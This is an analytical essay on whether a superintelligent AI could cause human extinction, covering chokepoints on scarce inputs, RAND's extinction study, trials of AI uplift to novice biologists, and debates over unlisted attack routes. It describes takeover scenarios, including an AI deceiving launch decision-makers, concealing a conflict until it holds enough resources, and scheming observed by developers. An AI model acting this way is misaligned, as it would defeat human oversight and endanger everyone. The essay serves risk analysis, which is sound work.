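Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that an AI far more intelligent than people would become powerful enough to kill everyone. A critical review in a newsletter, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, describes this step from intelligence to power as the weakest link in their case. People who trust in chokepoints try to say what would stand in the AI's way. Their argument has four premises:

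1. Killing a large part of humanity takes very large physical effects.
2. Only a few kinds of process have effects that large: the release of nuclear energy, organisms that reproduce themselves, chemistry on the scale of the atmosphere, the failure of infrastructure that keeps people alive, and armed force.
3. Each of these processes needs scarce inputs.
4. Governments and companies can watch those inputs or withhold them.

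If all four are true, then unlike a bare list of known routes, they give a reason to think that the narrow stage has few options.

The argument's safest premise is that nobody could kill most of the world's roughly eight billion people, spread across every inhabited continent, without changing the physical world a great deal. But a large effect can have a small cause. An epidemic can start with one infected person, and anyone who gains control of a government's existing weapons doesn't have to build their own. Defenders mostly guard against causes, so the size of the effect helps them less than it might seem to. The premise also concerns only deaths, and a takeover might require very few.

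The premise about kinds of process is harder to assess. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot 2026), a blog post by the engineer George Hotz, defends something like it. Hotz compares AI forecasts with a novel in which a machine takes over after discovering a quantum trick for manipulating matter. He argues that no such trick exists and that machines must obey the same physical laws as everyone else. This is a fair reply to forecasts that rely on such a trick, but an attacker might find a new use for ordinary chemistry or biology, which would require no new physics.

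### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the think tank RAND, tested the argument with an engineer and a mathematician in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. An attack that killed 99% of humanity would not count as success, because it would leave 80 million people alive.

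They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

**Nuclear war.** Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. The team supposed that an AI somehow launched them all, and concluded that some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Even if the targets were chosen to burn as much as possible, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

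The report also considered how an AI might bring about a nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, it examined AI in launch decisions, unauthorised access, and an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by any of these routes. This finding mainly concerns how much damage the warheads can do. It gives little assurance that defenders could keep an AI away from them, and a war that killed billions without causing extinction would still be a mass-casualty event.

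**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team still thought that an attacker could probably design pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak, which an AI would have to reach using robots or human helpers. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

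**Climate change.** The team considered an AI that accelerated the warming people already cause. Carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause extinction, since survivors could move to new habitats, even at the poles. But some other greenhouse gases are far more potent, last for hundreds or thousands of years, and can come from industrial plants. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role is unclear.

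In all three cases, the team thought that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

The AI would fail if it lacked any one of the four. Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed it scheming and deceiving. Only the control of physical systems looks like a chokepoint in the usual sense, where people can lock doors and disconnect machines. Preventing the AI from having the objective is a problem for the people who train it, and they can't solve it with physical security.

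The report concludes that extinction isn't plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody intends it, and that even then the attacker would have to overcome significant constraints. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain.

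This is less comforting than the team's original hypothesis. One of the study's three cases ended in a possible counterexample, and in another the team said it "cannot rule out" the threat. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario could be quite likely to work without being certain to. The study is good evidence that killing everyone is very difficult, but much weaker evidence that it is impossible. It barely addresses attacks that would kill most people but not all.

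### Why three fields?

Climate change was on RAND's list, but the team found that it could be lethal only when they looked beyond carbon dioxide. If they had considered only carbon dioxide, they would have ruled out the whole category. A list with the right headings can therefore still mislead, because whoever checks a heading is likely to test its most familiar example. The nuclear result is limited in a similar way, because it depends on the number of warheads that exist now. The world had more than 60,000 in the 1980s and could build more.

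The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of such dangers, went further in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. It also doubted RAND's method, because the researchers had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than they are would do.

One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should first name a strategy RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that an AI in control of a population could make some people kill the others, at any pace. This scenario describes what might follow a takeover and doesn't add a new kind of weapon.

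Who is right depends on what RAND's study is supposed to show. If it shows only that nobody has yet described a convincing scenario, the reader's demand is reasonable, because a single good counterexample would settle the matter. But if people cite the study as evidence that AI can't kill everyone, they need a reason to believe that the list is complete, and it isn't the critics' job to complete it for them. The demand also has a practical drawback, since a critic who thought of a new way to kill everyone would be unwise to post it on a public forum.

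The chokepoint argument itself mentions two other fields, infrastructure and armed force, that RAND did not treat as separate cases. A long failure of electricity, water and food supplies would kill a great many people, though probably not subsistence farmers who never depended on them. Armed force could reach those farmers, but hunting down everyone would take a very large number of soldiers or robots. Both could cause mass casualties, but neither seems an easier way to cause extinction than the three that RAND studied.

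An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single method had to kill everyone. RAND's report says that a capable adversary might well do so, and that a society that had already collapsed would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Three methods can be combined in four ways, and five methods in 26, so judging each method separately leaves out most of the possibilities. But an attacker who depends on two methods needs the inputs for both, so blocking either one may stop the attack.

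Physics may give a reason to think the list is complete. An attacker who wants to kill people everywhere must bring something to each of them, start something that spreads by itself, or change or remove something they all depend on. It is hard to think of a method that wouldn't fit one of these categories. But like other complete lists, this one is too broad to help a defender decide what to guard. For example, carbon dioxide and more potent greenhouse gases both belong in the third category, but they come from different factories.

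### How scarce the inputs are

Nuclear weapons are the best example for the argument from chokepoints. A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an AI with a perfect bomb design couldn't build one without it. Producing it takes enrichment plants or reactors, which are expensive and hard to hide, and international inspectors have decades of experience in accounting for it. The weakness of the example is that several governments already have nuclear weapons, so an attacker might try to use those instead of making one.

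Biology is very different because laboratories all over the world keep the equipment for medicine, farming and research, and banning it would do great harm. An organism also makes copies of itself, so a defender can't rely on the attacker running out of it. Defenders can still guard some inputs, such as samples of dangerous pathogens and made-to-order DNA. But much of the reassurance about biological weapons has come from the belief that few people have the skill to make them.

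Computing chips fall between the two. A few factories make the most advanced ones, and geohot notes that a single chip takes about three months to make. Once sold, the chips are spread over many data centres, where customers can rent time on them. Software also improves, so the same abilities may need fewer chips over time.

| Input | Who can produce it | Ordinary uses | Can a small amount become a large one? |
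|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Few states | Reactors, some research | No |
| Biological materials and equipment | Very many suppliers and laboratories | Medicine, farming, research | Organisms can; equipment can't |
| Advanced chips | Few factories | AI and computing in most industries | No, but better software needs fewer of them |

Chips also have a different place on the attack graph from fissile material, because they are an input to the AI rather than to one kind of weapon. Restricting them could therefore block routes that defenders haven't thought of, provided those routes need an AI of a certain ability. That makes chips the most general of the three chokepoints. But the restriction has to come before a hostile AI is running on enough chips to plan an attack. After that, defenders have to rely on the other two chokepoints.

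The argument can't assume that every process depends on something scarce, because scarcity varies too much from one process to another. That assumption is close to true for new nuclear weapons, but for biology its truth depends largely on whether laboratory skill is scarce.

### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

Biologists use the term *tacit knowledge* for know-how that people usually acquire by doing the work, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. If making a biological weapon requires a lot of it, written instructions aren't enough, so an AI that writes excellent ones may not help a beginner much.

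In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper from December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments which count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

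The Norwegian case shows that one determined person managed without the usual training, but we can't tell from it how many others would fail, and it involved explosives rather than virology. The conversations show that the models could give good instructions to experts who knew what to ask, but not whether a beginner could get the same instructions and carry them out.

The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google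 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), which is too small a difference to mean anything. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if part of the difficulty is seeing how to do something.

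But the AI may have helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. When they pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

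The result also depends on the models people had in 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only thing holding people back. It also reports that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The failures in the trial are therefore not a good measure of how much hands-on skill the work needs, since some were the AI's failures, which are becoming less common.

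Other evidence from 2026 suggests that practical skill still matters. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists told interviewers that AI couldn't match their knowledge of their own laboratories and field sites. One described a workplace that had considered automating the placement of fragile tissue samples under a microscope but decided a person would be more reliable. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good choice. However, a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Choosing the next experiment in original research is also a different task from helping someone repeat a published procedure.

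Automation may reduce the need for skill in another way. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when some equipment failed. It has also handled only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The skill has moved from the user to the people who run the laboratory, and they could in principle refuse a dangerous request.

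Specialists still disagree about how much a lack of laboratory skill holds non-experts back. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill remain significant barriers for them, but notes an analysis that considers these barriers overstated. Some SecureBio scientists think that relying on people's lack of laboratory experience is a weak security strategy. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, point out that "tacit knowledge" covers many kinds of know-how, and argue that some misuse would need only basic skills.

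These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish an obstacle, which makes an attack by any one beginner unlikely, from a chokepoint, which closes the route. Across both groups in the Active Site trial, nine of the 153 beginners, or about 6%, completed the core tasks. That is a large obstacle, and a real attacker would probably face a larger one, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. But if 100 people each had a 6% chance, we would expect six to succeed, so an obstacle of this size doesn't close the route.

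The skill barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill. A government programme can hire trained biologists, and an AI could try to hire or deceive them. The evidence from beginners can therefore help estimate how many more people could attempt an attack with AI's help, but it can't show that every biological route depends on a scarce skill that defenders control.

### Watching the inputs and withholding them

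A scarce input is a useful chokepoint only if someone can guard it. In RAND's climate scenario, for example, the attacker would need a large chemical industry to produce hundreds of megatons of gas, and would have to evade international monitoring the whole time. No AI discovery would hide an industry of that size, although an AI might find a better way to disguise its purpose.

Biological inputs are harder to watch because a dangerous order can look much like a legitimate one. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, but this doesn't cover equipment and samples that laboratories already own. A government can count large chip purchases more easily than it can find out what each customer is computing.

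AIs may also gain easier access to the physical world. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks good security practice could reduce the danger. But it sees no straightforward regulation that would prevent risky combinations of abilities without hindering innovation. If robots become as common as cars, defenders won't be able to keep them from an attacker without keeping them from everyone, and will have to depend on securing the software.

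### The industry an AI would have to replace

An AI also needs people to operate power stations, repair data centres and make replacement chips. If it killed them too early, it would soon shut down. According to RAND's report, the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down in that case. To survive without people, an AI would first have to replace a large part of the world's industry.

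Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues from physical chokepoints in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science but cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh accepts that machines could become better than the best humans, but does not accept that this would let them duplicate global supply chains overnight or prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught. Kaveh considers the comparison with chess misleading because moving the materials for a machine civilisation takes a long time, whoever does the planning.

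Kaveh mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Experience with hardware partly supports the objection. geohot describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes, and a three-week voyage from China that more computing can't shorten. An AI could plan around many such delays, for example by ordering spares or using a different design. But it couldn't avoid all of them, and building whole new industries would involve many delays.

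This makes self-sufficiency a different kind of chokepoint from uranium. The AI would need power, machines and spare parts to outlive the attack whatever weapon it used, so a defender doesn't have to know which one it would choose. The preparations would also be large and slow, which would give people time to notice them.

However, the argument applies only to an attacker that needs to survive. An AI that didn't care whether it kept running could attack before it had replaced anything. So could a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, if AI gave it the means. An AI might also need less industry than Kaveh expects. It could run for some years on existing solar panels and salvaged chips while it rebuilt, though nobody knows how few working robots would be enough. And an AI that ruled people instead of killing them could leave them to run the power stations.

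The buildup wouldn't have to be secret. In *AI 2027*, governments allow the AI's robot economy to grow because they believe it is working for them. Companies already have commercial reasons to automate factories, mines and warehouses, so they would do much of the buildup themselves. People could watch every step and still not object until it was too late to reverse. Each industry that people automate for their own purposes is one fewer that an AI would have to replace, so Kaveh's argument is much stronger for 2030 than for the "probably ever" in the title.

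## The argument that a superior optimizer will find an unlisted route

RAND and Kaveh both assessed plans that somebody had already described. People who expect an unlisted route think this leaves out the most important plans, which only a better planner would think of. A *superior optimizer* is an agent better than its opponents at finding actions that achieve its goals. The worry about such agents comes from computer security, where designers have long had to defend systems against people who may be cleverer than they are.

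### From computer security to AI

Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, just a card for the address where the company should post them. The friend was surprised that ants could come in the post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card. He calls this way of thinking the *security mindset*. Engineers usually think about how to make things work, whereas security professionals think about how someone could make them fail.

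Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a fictional dialogue in which a security professional describes a program that accepts one-kilobyte messages. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible messages, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. If random messages arrived at a billion per second, none of the bad ones would turn up before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work one out. Because the trouble comes from searching, anything that searches hard enough for a particular result can cause it, even without hostile intent.

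Many programmers imagine possible attacks and block each one, which the dialogue calls "ordinary paranoia". Suppose a computer keeps a file of its users' passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key, and has to think of every way an attacker might read it. Someone with the security mindset would rather not depend on the file staying secret, and stores only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. The computer can use a hash to check a password but can't turn it back into one, so the passwords have some protection even if an attacker reads the file.

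The dialogue borrows a real case from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies sent emails from addresses at donotreply.com and assumed that any replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received all the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have foreseen this by thinking hard about who might own the domain, but it could also have avoided the problem without foreseeing it, by using only addresses it controlled.

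Listing catastrophic plans and blocking each one looks like ordinary paranoia. Guarding something that every plan needs is closer to the hash, because it can stop plans that nobody foresaw. So the security mindset doesn't simply support the pessimists. Someone who has it would prefer a chokepoint to a list of plans, and would then worry about whether every route really goes through it.

Yudkowsky thinks even this is hopeless against a superintelligence. *AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, distinguishes security that keeps out a little brother, a major government, and a superintelligence. It calls the last unobtainable, and concludes that the first line of defence has to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. In the comments, Paul Christiano accepted that a system built to maximise something might do so extremely well, but thought it much more speculative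 that training would produce a malicious superintelligence. This is a gap in the analogy, because a bank knows that thieves exist, whereas the argument about unlisted routes only covers what would happen if an AI, or somebody using one, looked for a route.

### Forbidding one action at a time

Even if defenders notice a dangerous plan, forbidding it may not help much. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers forbid this, it switches to cocaine. When they forbid all known drugs, it sets out to develop a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it plans to pay people to do it instead.

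Each time the programmers forbid a plan, the AI takes the best option still allowed. This is usually very similar to the forbidden plan, because whatever made that plan attractive makes similar plans attractive too. Arbital calls this option the *nearest unblocked strategy* and gives three conditions for the problem: the AI chooses actions for their consequences, the domain is too complicated for people to describe everything close to the forbidden plan, and nobody has fully specified what they want. In tic-tac-toe, we can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is nearly equivalent, but we can't do the same for every way of making someone happy. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses sometimes respond in a similar way by adopting one that just escapes the wording of the law.

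Christiano agreed with most of this but expected sensible developers to avoid the problem, because an AI that maximises a simple goal minus a list of exceptions looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky suspected that more promising designs would also end up maximising something once people worked out the details. Arbital suggests letting an AI take only the kinds of action that people have approved, rather than any they haven't forbidden. That would help if developers control what the AI may do, but not if it has escaped their control or a criminal is using it.

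The same reasoning applies to defences outside the AI, except that here the attacker's next-best route may be much worse than the one blocked. Suppose an attacker has three routes, with a 60%, a 40% and a 5% chance of success. Blocking the best route lowers the attacker's chance only to 40%, but blocking the best two lowers it to 5%. How much a block achieves depends on whether there are close substitutes for what it takes away. Restricting a material that can sustain a nuclear explosion therefore achieves more than banning an intoxicating drug, because there are very few such materials and many such drugs.

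### The argument premise by premise

The argument starts from two premises and draws a conclusion about evidence:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI can search more possible plans than people can, or search among plans that people overlook.
2. A list of routes contains only what somebody has thought of.
3. So people's failure to find another route is weak evidence that none exists.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) supports the first premise with facts about speed. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to progress from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. An AI could also surprise us without being more intelligent than people overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that it could do so just by searching possibilities that humans find difficult to search.

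The second premise is close to true by definition. Arbital gives an example of what people can miss. Someone builds a machine that checks a password, puts it in a fortress, and proves mathematically that it only ever answers yes or no. An attacker can still work out the password from tiny differences in how long the machine takes to answer. The proof is correct, but the builder didn't think of time as part of the answer.

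The strength of this argument depends on how good people are at finding routes. Suppose we initially put the chance of an unlisted route at 50%, and experts then look for one and find nothing.

| Chance that the experts would have found a route if there was one | Chance that there is one, after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | just under 50% |

A good panel of experts could be near the top of the table for routes that a human criminal might find, so its failure to find one would be quite reassuring. The panel would be near the bottom for routes that only a superior optimizer could find, and we would learn almost nothing from its failure.

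But the figures in the second column never rise above 50%. A fruitless search can't make an unlisted route more likely than it seemed before, however poor the searchers were. To conclude that an AI would succeed, we must also assume that at least one working route lies outside the list, and that the AI could find it and carry it out with the resources it has before anyone stopped it. Most of the disagreement is about these two assumptions, which pessimists often defend by analogy with chess.

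### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We can't predict Stockfish's moves, because we would have to be at least as good at chess as it is, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. They think that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

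This is a good answer to people who think that a warning without a scenario must be empty. However, our confidence in Stockfish comes from an enormous record of games in which people and computers started from the same position. We have no such record of superintelligences competing with humanity. And in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

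An AI would not have to be flawless to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as clearly winning for itself, though a human can easily see that neither side can make progress. Stockfish still beats everyone, so a list of things an AI does badly is poor evidence that it would lose a conflict.

The review in Understanding AI objects to the chess analogy. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb were probably cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians controlled the money,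 the factories and the army, and they stayed in charge.

A human can also avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) therefore thinks we should ask whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, according to Kraus, that humans wouldn't know how to keep the other AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. More advisers could make things worse if they are unreliable, so this objection works only if people can solve at least part of the alignment problem.

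### Chess with pieces missing

In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without a piece, which tests whether skill can make up for a lack of resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, played the chess engine Stockfish at different odds. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces until the extra queen was decisive. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal took about 50 games to get a single win.

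This seemed to show that a large material advantage beats even vastly superior skill. But Stockfish plays as though its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that would work against an amateur. Several developers outside the main project for another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained versions of it to play at a material disadvantage against imitations of human players. These versions set problems that people tend to get wrong, and avoid exchanges that would simplify the game.

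*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best programs couldn't consistently beat strong players at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the trained version of Leela, playing without one of its rooks, scored 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses against 19 players in slow games with prize money. It also reports Leela's fast games against some of the world's best players.

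| Program and missing piece | Opponents | Program's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, no queen | One amateur, rated about 1100 | 1, 0, 9 |
| Leela, no rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166, slow games | 18, 8, 5 |
| Leela, no rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714, fast games | 39, 11, 9 |

In another test, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played it more than 400 times, with three minutes per player plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one of them, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, outscored Leela, by 20 points to 14.

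People had underestimated how large a disadvantage skill could overcome in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* calculated from the usual values of the pieces that losing its queen would reduce the program AlphaZero to a rating of about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. Yet in fast games, a human now has to be close to international master strength to break even with the program Leela when it plays without a queen. This improvement came mostly from better modeling of how opponents go wrong, and very little of it came from calculating further ahead. Without its queen, Leela plays worse if it examines more than about 800 positions per move, because its style becomes too much like an ordinary program's.

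Time also made a large difference. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that Leela played about 600 rating points better in fast games than in slow ones, because slow games give humans time to notice its traps. With plenty of time, an international master who is given an extra rook should be able to hold it level. With a big enough advantage, even an inexperienced player can win. One contributor to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games, but beat Leela after roughly nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The online results probably also overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting.

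These games don't show how many extra pieces humanity has. titotal thinks armies and control of the electricity supply might be worth much more than a queen, particularly if people caught a hostile AI early. But secrecy and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. In chess, an opponent's rook never changes sides, and both players know when the game has started. An AI might hide the conflict until it had gathered enough resources to win, which would remove much of the advantage people expect to have.

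### What planning can do without experiments

An AI could know every relevant law of physics and still be unable to work out what follows from them. An exact quantum description of 28 electrons, with space divided into only ten points in each direction, needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, but the accurate ones quickly become slow as the number of electrons grows. If a method's running time grows with the fourth power of that number, and it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it would take 19,000 years for 10,000. An AI might find a better method, but a good one may not exist for every problem.

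Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, discuss *chaotic* systems, which are also hard to predict because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and more intelligence can't recover information that nobody could measure precisely enough. They suggest that chaos in the brain may also make it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period.

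Several readers replied that an agent can control things it can't predict. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, without calculating its whole path. A sensible attacker would likewise choose plans that don't depend on next month's weather. This seems right, but it also restricts the attacker, because a plan that needs continual corrections needs someone or something in place to make them. Defenders then have more chances to notice the plan than if the attacker could start it and leave.

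Other predictions fail because nobody has done the right experiment. Understanding AI argues that living things, wars and elections are so complicated that even the cleverest planner needs trial and error, which takes time. Kraus summarises the book's reply that a superintelligence would run better simulations, learn more from existing data, design things with large safety margins, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus thinks these methods could speed up research a great deal without making it easy. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI might still master fields that are now too hard for humans.

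The limits of human knowledge can also help an attacker. Arbital argues that someone from the 11th century who saw a drawing of an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work. If there are useful facts we don't know, some working plans may look like nonsense to us even when we see them. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our intelligence, if it has too many possibilities, too irregularly arranged, for us to search for all the best strategies, and if our knowledge of it doesn't let us easily rule possibilities out. Even chess becomes rich when people play it in a real room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win that aren't chess moves, such as bribing the opponent or switching the pieces when nobody is looking.

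We might expect unfamiliar plans to be rare, because a superintelligence would be bound by the same laws of physics as we are. AlphaZero taught itself chess and mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that a superintelligence's power stations would also be kinds that humans had at least considered. Readers objected that the play of strong Go programs looks less familiar than AlphaZero's chess, and that the world is much richer than either game. Energy may also be a favourable example, because its physics is unusually well understood and people have had a good chance to list the options. We know much less about what designed organisms could do.

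### Nanotechnology as the standard example

When pessimists name a technology that defenders might fail to guard against, they often choose molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that machines the size of large molecules could copy themselves and build objects by placing small groups of atoms exactly where a designer wanted them. Yudkowsky has described such machines spreading unnoticed through the air and killing everyone at once, as a minimum estimate of what a superintelligence could do. In his book with Soares, an AI invents microscopic factories after starting a pandemic. The book cites living things as evidence that such factories are possible, since a tree is in a sense a factory that turns air into wood and makes more trees. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough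 to design new forms of life.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled it would need more "fingers" than could fit into the space. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied in 2003 that the proposal didn't need fingers, and that the parts of a cell that make proteins already position molecules so that they react. Smalley answered that those parts work in water and can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing could become.

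Critics also object that an attacker would need a first machine that worked, then a second that the first could build, and so on up to a weapon that reached everyone. Many inventions that seemed possible in theory have turned out to be useless in practice. If the attacker could run almost no experiments, an error at any stage could ruin the plan.

Despite these objections, the general idea of nanotechnology breaks no law of physics, since cells are tiny machines that copy themselves using common materials. But nobody has shown that the harder, more versatile machines Drexler had in mind would work, or that any intelligence could design them mostly by calculation. They also might not avoid every chokepoint, because an attacker who began with biological materials might have to order DNA, which suppliers can screen. And nanotechnology is no longer really unlisted, because people have argued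 about it for forty years. It works better as an example of how a new technology could make a list out of date than as evidence that one will.

### Who has to prove what

Someone who warns of an unlisted route can't name it without putting it on the list. If they name nothing, critics say there is no evidence, and if they name something speculative like nanotechnology, critics attack that instead. But optimists could reasonably complain that nobody can prove there is no unknown danger. Arbital explains the difficulty by comparing engineering with computer security. An engineer building a bridge needs a design that stands up, while someone securing a computer needs one that survives every attack opponents can think of. Years of failed attacks make it more likely that the computer is secure but don't prove it.

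Being unable to rule out a route is enough to reject a claim that catastrophe is impossible, but not to support a claim that it is nearly certain. Kraus considers Yudkowsky overconfident for telling a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, but also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Both criticisms seem fair, because a figure of 99.5% needs more support than the premises about search and imagination, and failing to imagine a route doesn't reduce the probability to zero.

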